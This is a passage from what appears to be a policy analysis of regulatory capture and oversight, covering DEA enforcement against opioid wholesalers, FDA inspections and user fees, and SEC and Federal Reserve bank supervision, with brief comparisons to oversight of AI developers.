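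A 1971 regulation also required each wholesaler to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report them to the local DEA office. These included orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that departed substantially from a normal pattern. Even after reporting an order, a wholesaler had to avoid shipping drugs that were likely to be diverted.

The committee's staff showed how much could be learned from ARCOS when they asked DEA for the records of a few rural districts in West Virginia. Between 2006 and 2012, the Sav-Rite No. 1 pharmacy in Kermit, a town of 406 people, received about 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, the two main opioid painkillers. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same area each received between 1.48 million and 2.66 million doses from 2006 to 2016. Per year, Sav-Rite received nearly eight times as much as the busiest of them. Some of its customers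 surely came from outside Kermit, but the figure was unusual enough to justify a visit.

McKesson supplied much of this. In 2007 it shipped an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to Sav-Rite, 36 times the limit in McKesson's own monitoring program. The company's file on the pharmacy contained a single document, in which the owner declared that the pharmacy filled only legitimate prescriptions.

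In 2008 DEA set up a national database for suspicious-order reports. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had signed agreements with DEA after earlier violations. The others reported to DEA's local offices, which did not pass the reports on. When the inspector general asked several offices for the reports, staff could not find them. All three big wholesalers had signed agreements that called for extra reporting, so the eight firms may have covered a good part of the trade. But the agreements lasted five years at most, and by the time of the review only one firm still had to report to headquarters.

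### Fines and suspensions

By 2005, the DEA had decided that pursuing doctors and pharmacies one at a time was not working. It turned to the wholesalers as a "chokepoint", because a few companies handled most of the supply. Officials met wholesalers individually and showed them which of their customers had worrying ordering habits. In 2006 and 2007, they also sent all registered distributors three letters about their duties.

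Legal action followed. DEA can serve an order to show cause, which starts a case for revoking a registration but lets the business carry on in the meantime. If it finds an imminent danger to the public, it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops the registrant from handling controlled drugs at once. Each warehouse has its own registration, so DEA could suspend one without cutting off a company's deliveries everywhere. The committee's staff recorded these settlements with the big three:

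| Settlement | Company | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | AmerisourceBergen | None |
| May 2008 | McKesson | $13.25 million |
| October 2008 | Cardinal Health | $34 million |
| May 2012 | Cardinal Health | $34 million |
| January 2017 | McKesson | $150 million |

The fines total about $231 million over ten years. At their 2017 rate, the three companies took in that much revenue in a little over four hours. The fines were larger relative to profit, but they did not stop repeat offenses. DEA alleged in 2012 that Cardinal had broken its 2008 agreement, and in the 2017 settlement McKesson acknowledged that it had at times broken its own. The later case against McKesson involved 12 warehouses, about a third of its total.

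Even so, DEA's pressure changed how the companies behaved. AmerisourceBergen began blocking suspicious orders a month after its settlement. Before that, it had reported them but shipped them anyway. Cardinal rewrote its policy on suspicious orders a month before it settled in 2012. McKesson sent DEA no suspicious-order reports about West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, the year DEA served a warrant on one of its warehouses, and then sent more than 10,000 in about four years. This is good evidence for the argument that a small number of firms is easier to oversee, since one case could change the practice of a company that supplied pharmacies nationwide. But this kind of oversight required DEA to keep bringing cases, which it did not do.

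According to the inspector general, DEA issued 59 immediate suspension orders in fiscal 2011, 45 in 2012, 14 in 2013 and five in 2015. The orders covered every kind of registrant, including doctors and pharmacies. After suspending Cardinal's warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, in February 2012, DEA did not suspend another wholesaler for six years.

The Lakeland case helps explain the decline. In its *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2012), Cardinal asked a court in Washington to stop DEA from enforcing the suspension. The judge temporarily blocked the suspension because DEA had not shown why Cardinal posed an imminent threat. Later that month, after seeing more evidence, the judge let the suspension stand but criticized DEA for holding back evidence at the start and, as a government lawyer on the case recalled, for "cutting corners". That lawyer soon became head of the DEA legal section that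 handled such cases. DEA's lawyers began to ask for more proof before approving a suspension, often including testimony from a medical expert.

Investigators resented this, and a former acting head of DEA described relations between the two groups as "toxic". Prosecutors also often asked DEA to wait while they built criminal cases. Suspensions fell partly because a big campaign against Florida clinics and pharmacies had raised the earlier totals. But by the inspector general's counts, suspensions in the rest of the country also fell, from about 26 a year between 2010 and 2012 to about eight a year between 2013 and 2017.

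### The 2016 Act

In April 2016 Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which made suspensions harder to justify. DEA already had to show an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", which the law had not defined. The Act defined it as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse would occur without the suspension. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) later described this as "an even higher threshold". The Act also let companies facing revocation submit a plan to correct their faults.

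The wholesalers' trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Management Association, had wanted the law for years and had pushed for it. *Prescription-drug abuse legislation signed into law* (2016), in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Commerce, called it "a feather in the cap" of the association. The National Law Review noted that both chambers passed it by unanimous consent, so there was no roll-call vote. Olson's theory fits this episode better than it fitted the Bell bill, because other large firms had paid to fight that bill, while the 2016 Act threatened no large company. Those with the most to lose were future victims of addiction, who could not know they would be victims, and the DEA, which had to enforce whatever Congress passed.

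The Act's defenders had a reasonable case too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018), federal drug law aims both to keep dangerous drugs out of illegal hands and to make sure that patients can get them for legitimate needs such as pain relief. Suspending a warehouse can interrupt deliveries to honest pharmacies as well as crooked ones. Because the government can do this before the company has a hearing, it is fair to ask for strong evidence. The judge in the Cardinal case had found DEA's first presentation inadequate under the old law.

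Defenders of the Act can also point out that suspensions had already fallen from 59 to five before Congress passed it, so it can't have caused that drop. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of DEA, told the inspector general that the new standard mainly required investigators to hand over evidence promptly. If the harm was a year old, he said, they would have to use an order to show cause instead of a suspension.

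That concession matters because, from 2010 to 2017, the head of DEA took nearly ten months on average to decide such a case after a judge had made a recommendation, and the registrant could stay in business throughout. Delays in ARCOS data made the problem worse. Because some companies reported only quarterly, DEA could wait a year for a complete set of figures, and by then a wholesaler could argue that the threat was no longer immediate.

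Some legislators tried to undo the change. A Senate bill, the DEA Enforcement and Authority Act of 2019, would have replaced "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" with "probable cause". A proposed House amendment would have used a "reasonably foreseeable risk" of an imminent threat instead. Congress had not amended the law as of September 2019.

### Information, legal power and will

DEA could have failed because it didn't know enough, because the law tied its hands or because it didn't try hard enough. Lack of information is the weakest explanation. The companies' reports to ARCOS did contain errors, and staff spent more time correcting them than looking for patterns. DEA says this is why, before about 2010, it used ARCOS mainly to strengthen cases it had begun for other reasons. But in late 2005 its officials used the previous month's ARCOS reports to question McKesson about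 sales to six internet pharmacies, so DEA could act on the data when it chose to. DEA officials later told the committee's staff that they should have done more in West Virginia between 2006 and 2009.

Legal power mattered more, though mostly later and against large companies. In fiscal 2018, under the new standard, DEA issued as many suspensions as in the previous three years combined, so the Act did not stop it from acting against registrants in general. But wholesalers had better lawyers than most doctors. In May 2018 DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, and a court blocked the order within weeks. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, explains in *Pharmacies* that the judge thought the suspension was probably arbitrary. DEA withdrew the suspension but kept open a slower case to revoke the company's registration.

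Most of the evidence points to a lack of will, or at least to bad priorities. In 2006, when West Virginia and New Mexico had the highest overdose death rates in the country, the DEA had two diversion investigators in West Virginia. It said it was concentrating on Florida. Nationally, it had 509 such investigators in 2007 and 511 in 2017, while the number of people and businesses they regulated rose from about 1.29 million to more than 1.7 million.

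Very few of the registrants were wholesalers, so DEA had enough investigators to concentrate on the largest ones. Assigning 20 investigators to each of the six companies that shipped three-quarters of the pills would have taken 120 people, less than a quarter of its force. Instead, headquarters gave local offices a fixed schedule of inspections and judged them on whether they completed it. One investigator complained of having to inspect the same registrants over and over. Money was not the main obstacle, since fees from registrants pay for this work and the account held $175 million in 2017.

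DEA could also limit the opioid supply without acting through the wholesalers, because each year it sets a quota for how much of each of the most tightly controlled drugs manufacturers may produce. Between 2002 and 2013 it raised the quota for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms to 153,750. It made its first large cut, of about a quarter, in 2017, under rules that had always let it consider "any relevant factor". According to AmerisourceBergen, wholesalers and other distributors shipped only 57 percent of the opioids that the quotas allowed between 2006 and 2012, so an earlier cut would probably have had to be deeper than a quarter to reduce sales.

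DEA's diversion staff wanted to bring more cases, and the industry had to go to Congress to change the law, much as AT&T had gone to the Defense Department. This doesn't look much like regulatory capture of the agency itself. But the DEA didn't look at data it already had, which can help an industry nearly as much as a friendly agency would.

### The 2022 settlement

State and local governments imposed the largest penalty. Thousands of lawsuits led to a national agreement with the three wholesalers. The companies announced it in July 2021, and it took effect in April 2022. Fierce Pharma, in *Johnson & Johnson, drug distributors finalize $26B opioid settlement*, reported that 46 states and more than 90 percent of the local governments that had sued were taking part. Alabama, Oklahoma, New Hampshire and Washington State had stayed out.

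*Three Major Drug Distributors Reach $19.5-Bn Opioid Settlement* (DCAT Value Chain Insights) reports that McKesson would pay up to $7.4 billion over 18 years, AmerisourceBergen $6.1 billion and Cardinal Health $6 billion. The National Opioid Settlement (2024), the official source on the agreements, now puts the wholesalers' total at up to $21 billion, about 90 times what DEA obtained from the same companies in a decade. The wholesalers admitted no wrongdoing and wrote in *Distributors Announce Proposed Opioid Settlement Agreement* that they "strongly dispute" the allegations.

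The agreement also created a clearinghouse that combines the three companies' data. Each wholesaler must consider the others' shipments as well as its own when it looks for suspicious orders, according to the National Opioid Settlement's *Executive Summary* (2022). No company could solve this problem alone, because a pharmacy could move to another wholesaler or split a large order among several so that each saw an ordinary one. AmerisourceBergen dropped Tug Valley Pharmacy in West Virginia in 2009, after reporting 36 suspicious orders from it in one month, and McKesson took the pharmacy on in 2015. Only DEA could see a pharmacy's total orders, and its policy was not to tell wholesalers which customers it suspected, out of concern for the customers' legal rights.

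AI companies have a similar blind spot. If one developer bans a customer for trying to build malware, the customer can open an account with another, and neither company sees the whole pattern. Three or four frontier developers could fairly easily set up a shared record of such customers, but hundreds would find it nearly impossible. The record would also miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

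Having few firms helped here. Government lawyers could reach most of the country's medicine supply by negotiating with three companies, which was far easier than a deal with 900 wholesalers would have been. Courts could then turn the promised reforms into binding orders, as in Michigan's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022). Still, the three had shipped less than half of the opioids at the height of the problem, and CVS, Walgreens and Walmart reached separate agreements in late 2022. The clearinghouse also came 17 years after DEA had identified the wholesalers as the chokepoint. By then heroin and fentanyl, which do not pass through a wholesaler's warehouse, had long been driving the rise in deaths.

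## Drug makers and the Food and Drug Administration

Three companies distributed most of America's medicines, but thousands of plants and pharmacies on several continents make them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell in the United States and inspects the plants that produce them. If a few firms are easier to oversee than many, FDA oversight should be weakest where the firms it regulates are smallest and most scattered.

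### The New England Compounding Center

On September 18, 2012, doctors at Vanderbilt University in Nashville diagnosed fungal meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord, in an otherwise healthy patient. Within a month there were 137 cases in ten states and 12 deaths, according to Public Citizen's *An Ongoing Public Health Catastrophe*. Investigators traced the outbreak to three contaminated lots of a steroid injected for back pain, from the New England Compounding Center in Framingham, Massachusetts. A year later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2013) counted 751 cases and 64 deaths. CDC later added two cases, one in a patient who developed meningitis 26 months after the injection.

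Compounding means mixing a medicine for a patient who can't use a factory-made product, such as a child who can't swallow pills. States license the pharmacies that do this, while the FDA regulates manufacturers. The Framingham company was licensed as a pharmacy but operated like a manufacturer, shipping about 17,000 vials of the steroid to clinics in 23 states.

Both regulators had known about the company for ten years. FDA inspectors visited in 2002, after patients who had received one of its steroids developed meningitis-like symptoms. At a meeting the next year, the FDA agreed that Massachusetts should take the lead. The state's pharmacy board proposed to discipline the company in 2004 and settled for milder terms in 2006. That December the FDA sent a warning letter, and the company replied that the agency had no jurisdiction. The FDA took almost two years to answer and did not inspect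 again until people were dying.

The law was partly to blame. In 1997 Congress had exempted compounders from the approval process if they met certain conditions, one of which restricted advertising. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising restriction in 2002, and federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest of the provision survived. The FDA's powers over a pharmacy therefore depended on where it was.

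Regulators had no trouble finding the company. Having many small firms weakened oversight less directly, because no single compounder was important enough to force anyone to settle who was responsible for overseeing them, whereas nobody doubted that the FCC was responsible for AT&T.

Congress settled the question with the Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013. The act removed the advertising restriction, so that the other conditions applied nationwide. It also created the outsourcing facility, a category for compounders that ship in bulk without individual prescriptions. These facilities register with the FDA, follow manufacturing standards and accept federal inspections. Registration is voluntary, but a pharmacy that doesn't register may compound only for individual prescriptions. In effect, the act separated a small number of large compounders from the many other pharmacies and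 gave the FDA a list of them.

Compounding pharmacies' ingredient suppliers are still a problem. Plants that supplied only these pharmacies were 18 percent of all ingredient makers but 72 percent of those that drew FDA regulatory action over five years, according to an agency finding quoted in a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group.

The Framingham company was at least easy to punish. It went bankrupt within months, and a court eventually sentenced its co-owner, Barry Cadden, to more than 14 years in prison. No cabinet secretary wrote letters on the company's behalf, as the defense secretary had for AT&T.

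### Thousands of plants, 200 inspectors

The same problem exists on a larger scale overseas. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) has criticized the FDA's foreign inspections since the late 1990s. One complaint, according to the trade publisher RAPS, was that the FDA did not know how many foreign plants it needed to inspect. Counts of drug plants still vary with what they include. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 13,711 registered drug establishments for fiscal 2025, including blood banks and makers of animal medicines. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 5,953 sites making human drugs for the American market, of which 1,704 produce medical gases such as oxygen.

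About 43 percent of the 5,953 sites are abroad, but the share is higher for ordinary medicines. GAO reported that in March 2021, 73 percent of the plants making active ingredients for the United States and 52 percent of those making finished drugs were overseas.

The FDA inspected 11 percent of foreign plants in 2010 and 21 percent in 2016, but the share then fell, according to Claims Journal (2019). After the pandemic stopped travel, the agency made three foreign inspections from March to October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years, according to Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program*. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections in fiscal 2023, a total still 36 percent below 2019's.

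In fiscal 2025 the FDA made 546 foreign inspections, almost the same as the year before, while domestic inspections rose from 432 to 702. At the 2025 foreign rate, which is roughly the same as in 2016, the FDA would inspect the average foreign plant about once every five years.

Staffing is the main limit on FDA inspections. The vacancy rate among investigators rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024, and some investigators travel up to 75 percent of the time, according to GAO. A new inspector needs two to three years of training. In March 2026 the agency had 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and planned to hire 45 more (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). That is one inspector for every 30 human drug sites, not counting animal drug sites.

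Advance notice also makes inspection results hard to interpret. Domestic inspections are almost always unannounced, but the FDA has generally warned foreign plants up to 12 weeks ahead, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In fiscal 2025, 8 percent of inspections in China ended in the worst of the FDA's three grades, compared with about 22 percent in the United States. Chinese plants may be better run, or they may have had time to tidy up, since only 19 percent of the inspections by the FDA's China office that year were unannounced. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, put that share at 61 percent for fiscal 2026 so far, and at 87 percent for the India office, up from 47 percent. If the Chinese failure rate rises now that more inspections are unannounced, the earlier grades were probably too lenient.

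Fewer drug companies would make oversight only somewhat easier. If ten companies bought all 5,953 sites, inspectors would still have to visit every site, but they would have only ten head offices to hold responsible and ten sets of quality rules to learn. Inspectors would save more work if production itself moved into fewer places, as frontier AI training has so far but drug manufacturing has not.

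### Who pays the reviewers

FDA's reviews of new drugs are far better funded than its plant inspections because the industry pays for the reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays one fee when it applies to sell a new drug and a yearly fee for each approved product. Based on the totals in FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, a full application fee is about $4.3 million and the yearly fee is about $404,000.

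The law has some sensible protections against the risks of funding drug reviews through fees. The application fee is due on submission, so the FDA gets the same money whether or not it approves the drug. Only approved products owe the yearly fees, which make up 80 percent of the target revenue, but a formula fixes the total in advance and the FDA divides it among the products. Approving more drugs therefore lowers the fee for each without bringing in more money. Congress also can't quietly replace taxes with fees, because the FDA may collect fees only if its ordinary funding, and its own spending on reviews from that funding, stay above their 1997 levels after inflation.

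Even so, fees supplied $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on reviewing drugs in fiscal 2025, or 77 percent. They supported most of 5,153 full-time positions, compared with those 200 inspectors. The industry has mainly paid for capacity in areas where it wants the FDA to make decisions. Fees under this law can pay for inspections tied to an application but not for routine visits to a plant already in business, though a separate law charges makers of generic drugs.

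The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA and the industry negotiate the next version before Congress sees it. The current round took 127 sessions, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), the minutes of the closing meeting on May 15, lists eight FDA officials and 14 industry representatives. Most of the 14 came from trade associations, mainly the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), and the rest from member companies such as Pfizer, Amgen and Eli Lilly.

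No patient or consumer group was at that meeting. The FDA consults such groups separately. It held a public meeting on the draft in September 2026 and took comments until mid-October. By then the two sides had agreed on the terms, which are due in Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

The talks have changed the proposed terms. An earlier plan would have charged companies a $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trial overseas. By April 2026, this had become a discount of about $2 million for running that trial in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The proposed terms that the FDA published in August include such a discount, worth half the application fee, and leave review-time targets unchanged, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*.

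The trade association BIO (2026) argues that fees add to public funding rather than replace it, and that they don't change any safety standard or force the FDA to take shortcuts. This is correct on paper, but Congress is under heavy pressure to accept whatever the FDA and drug makers bring it. If it let the law lapse in September 2027, the FDA would lose three-quarters of its review budget, and the reserves it held at the end of fiscal 2025 would last about 11 weeks. This gives the FDA a strong reason to keep the talks friendly, even without any corruption.

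### Approvals close to the deadline

In return for the fees, the FDA has agreed to a goal of deciding on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the extra reviewers the fees paid for and how much from the deadlines.

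Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether the review deadlines did harm. They found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines since the fee law took effect. They then looked at what happened once patients were taking the drugs, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

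The drugs approved near a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons as the other drugs, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious. If one in 100 of the other drugs had been withdrawn, about five in 100 of the deadline drugs would have been. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is good evidence of a difference but leaves its size very uncertain.

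FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the link was no longer statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and colleagues also corrected their data but stood by the finding. A harder objection to answer is that reviewers may take the full time over difficult drugs, which may be riskier whenever they are approved. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors examined more kinds of safety problem and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

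Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law had also saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. If both findings are roughly right, the deadlines were worth having and caused some avoidable harm. The FDA settled its review goals in talks with the companies whose drugs it was reviewing. This matters for the question of capture because any effect the goals had on safety came about without anyone having to bribe or even persuade an individual reviewer.

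### Lobbying by an industry of many firms

Drug companies also spend heavily on lobbying and campaign contributions. In *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry in the United States*, Wouters (2020) added up disclosures from 1999 to 2018. The industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying, an average of $233 million a year and more than any other industry. It gave another $414 million to federal candidates, parties and outside groups, and $877 million to state candidates and committees. Of the 40 members of Congress who received the most, 39 sat on committees that handled health legislation.

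These totals are large because the industry is large and because government decides so much about it, from patents to what Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, will pay. They don't show how market power affects spending. No drug maker comes near the 82 percent of telephones that Bell served. An industry of the same size with half as many firms might spend more or less, and we can't tell which from one industry's total.

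The big drug companies mostly paid for their own lobbying instead of leaving it to their trade association, PhRMA. PhRMA accounted for $422 million, only 9 percent of the industry's federal lobbying. The next 19 organizations, most of them individual companies, spent $2.2 billion, an average of nearly $6 million a year each.

Olson's reasoning allows for this, since a company with 5 percent of a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbying. Many drug makers also have monopolies, because a patent makes a company the only seller of a drug for years. Three companies have long supplied nearly all US insulin. So an industry can be unconcentrated as a whole and still consist of firms rich enough to lobby alone. Splitting one giant AI developer into four would probably leave four companies that could each lobby alone.

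The trade associations matter more in the user-fee talks. In Olson's account, large groups organize when they can offer benefits only to members, and a place in negotiations with the FDA is that kind of benefit. Congress made the associations more valuable to their members by including the talks in the renewal of the law.

Money did not always win. In 2022 Congress let Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, which the industry had fought for years.

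### What approval before sale adds

Although the FDA depends on fees, it has a power over new drugs that neither the FCC nor the DEA had over the firms they regulated. It got this power after two disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require the company to test its product for safety. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol and it did not.

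The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set time, the company could sell it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked and made companies wait for FDA approval. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking the company that wanted to sell it for more data.

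The FCC allowed AT&T's maintenance spending because its staff had not proved it unreasonable, and the DEA had to show an imminent danger to suspend a wholesaler. Since the 1962 change, a regulator's uncertainty has instead counted against the drug company, which can't sell a drug until it has resolved the FDA's doubts. The company therefore has a strong reason to hand over its data quickly. Pre-deployment testing of AI models gives a government this advantage only if the developer has to wait for the government's answer before releasing the model.

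Approval also makes the number of firms matter less. The makers of new drugs apply to the FDA with their trial results and a fee, so the agency doesn't have to find them. It can also refuse a drug if the plant that would make it doesn't meet manufacturing standards.

This protection covers only products that go through the approval process, however. The Framingham steroid never had FDA approval, and 46 percent of the sites in the agency's catalog make only products that need no approved application, mostly medical gases but also many over-the-counter drugs. The approval check can also fail. In 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, reached American patients from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected because staff had confused it with a similarly named plant. In fiscal 2025 the agency made 156 inspections in support of applications. Its revised guide for these inspections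 puts more weight on alternatives to visiting in person, according to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*.

After approving a drug, the FDA again has to find problems itself. About 90 percent of American prescriptions are for generics, and the agency has only periodically tested samples of drugs already on sale. In November 2026, after a ProPublica investigation into this, it announced that it would test more of them for impurities and other defects, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026).

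Requiring approval also has drawbacks. An agency left to itself will tend to be too slow, because people harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while most of those who die waiting for a good one never find out that it could have saved them. The fee law was meant to shorten these delays. Approval also favors firms that are already rich, much as Stigler would have expected, because a company has to pay for years of clinical trials before it earns anything. The fee law helps small companies a little. In fiscal 2025 it excused ten of them from the fee on their first application, but the larger exemption, for drugs that treat rare diseases, is open to companies of any size.

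## Wall Street banks and the supervisors inside them

The FDA has the most power over a drug company before a product goes on sale. Bank supervisors have no comparable point of control because banks take on new risks every day, so governments have tried to watch the largest ones continuously. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and regulators require eight of them to hold extra capital because they are so large and so connected to other firms. Capital is funding from a bank's owners rather than its lenders. It absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses.

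### The SEC's voluntary program

Before 2004, five Wall Street investment banks had no main supervisor in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, regulated the brokerages that Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley owned, but not their parent companies. That year the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities program, which let it supervise a whole group if the parent company agreed.

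The banks had two reasons to agree, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The European Union had begun to require foreign securities firms to show that a regulator in their home country supervised the entire group, or face restrictions on their European business. A bank that joined could also calculate its brokerage's required capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard rule. One version of the standard rule had limited a brokerage's debt to 15 times its capital, and the new program had no such limit. This change probably contributed less to the banks' heavy borrowing before the crisis than critics often claim, because the old limit applied to the brokerages and not to their parent companies, and the large brokerages mostly used another version of the rule.

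In return, each parent company had to hold capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. It also had to keep enough cash to last a year without new unsecured loans, file regular financial reports and open its books to inspectors. These requirements gave the SEC a detailed view of the banks' finances. After two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed in June 2007, SEC staff checked the bank's capital and cash every day.

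But the SEC had few people to do this work. About 13 monitors, in teams of three per firm, worked mostly through periodic meetings and informal conversations, and seven more people carried out inspections. The SEC put the program's total staff at about 25. At the end of 2007 the five banks together had assets of more than $4 trillion, or about $170 billion per staff member.

### What the SEC knew about Bear Stearns

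Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in the week of March 10, 2008. By its own figures, it met the program's capital requirement throughout that week, and its cash reserves had risen from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to as much as $21 billion in early March. Its lenders refused to lend even against high-quality securities. The program's designers had assumed that a bank in trouble might lose its unsecured loans but could always borrow against good collateral. On March 16, JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the bank with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

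The SEC's inspector general found that the staff had noticed most of the warning signs at Bear Stearns and done little about them, but did not claim that poor oversight caused the collapse. The staff knew before Bear Stearns joined the program that its holdings of mortgage securities had grown past its internal limits. They also knew that its mortgage risk managers were short of staff, at times lacked expertise in these securities, and sat close enough to the traders to raise doubts about their independence. The SEC did not ask the bank to borrow less, although its assets were about 33 times its capital and a fall of roughly 3 percent in their value would have wiped out the owners' stake.

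Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the inspector general, found no sign that SEC staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. The staff acted as though they had no right to demand more as long as the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent. The SEC had also let four of the five banks start using the new capital method before it finished inspecting them, and so gave up its best chance to demand changes. It had published criteria for judging the program's success, but none dealt directly with a bank's failure and the damage that would do.

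On September 26, 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program. He blamed its design in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (Cox, 2008), saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could leave whenever they liked. By then Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to the Federal Reserve's supervision, which left the SEC with no banks to supervise under the program.

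Cox was partly right, because a supervisor whose authority depends on the firm's consent will hesitate to make demands that might lead the firm to withdraw. But a bank that left would have lost its easier capital rule and perhaps part of its European business, so the SEC had more leverage than it used. Compulsory supervision did not do much better at Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve had full legal power to oversee. In November 2008 the government had to rescue Citigroup with new capital and a guarantee on about $300 billion of its assets.

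### Examiners with desks at the bank

The New York branch of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, supervises most of the Wall Street giants. It had long used embedded examiners, who work inside the supervised firm with continuing access to its staff and records. Some people now propose the same arrangement for AI companies. In 2009 the New York Fed's new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim could talk to anyone and ask anything, on condition that the results stayed secret.

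After interviewing dozens of employees, Beim concluded that the main obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, describes his 27-page report on how managers used consensus and layers of review to water down examiners' findings. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Several people told Beim that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had been slow to look for problems or follow them up. One supervisor described the experience as regulatory capture. According to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase. ICBA is the trade association of small banks, which have long complained that large banks get gentler treatment.

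Beim also found that in-house examiners depended on good relations with bankers to do their jobs, and that many thought avoiding confrontation helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump*. They had reason to think so, because an examiner can demand documents but needs a cooperative banker to explain which ones matter. The banker can make the examiner's work easy or miserable without breaking any rule. So embedding examiners in a bank narrows the information gap, but it also gives the bank a way to reward friendly examiners.

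Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up. In late 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with bank compliance experience, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften this finding, and they dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* broadcast parts of them in September 2014.

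One recording concerned a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold shares for it, which helped Santander look better capitalized. A senior New York Fed supervisor thought the deal "legal but shady", and his team planned to press Goldman about it, but at the meeting they asked only a few polite questions. Afterward they worried that they had been too tough, and one colleague said they did not want to discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

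The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit in 2014, mainly because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so it never decided who was right about Goldman's policy. The broadcast also used only a small part of the recordings. Still, the supervisors' recorded remarks closely match what Beim's interviewees had described two years before Segarra arrived. In November 2014, U.S. senators questioned Dudley at a hearing about the recordings and about similar complaints from the team at JPMorgan. Dudley compared a supervisor to a fire warden, who keeps a building from burning down, and resisted the comparison with a police officer on patrol.

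The 2012 losses at JPMorgan had already shown that a large team of examiners could fail to examine a risky part of a bank. Traders in JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion that year on complex bets on corporate debt. About 110 examiners from the New York Fed and another federal regulator worked at the bank, but none worked in the unit that placed the bets. The Fed's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had spotted risks in that unit years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did.

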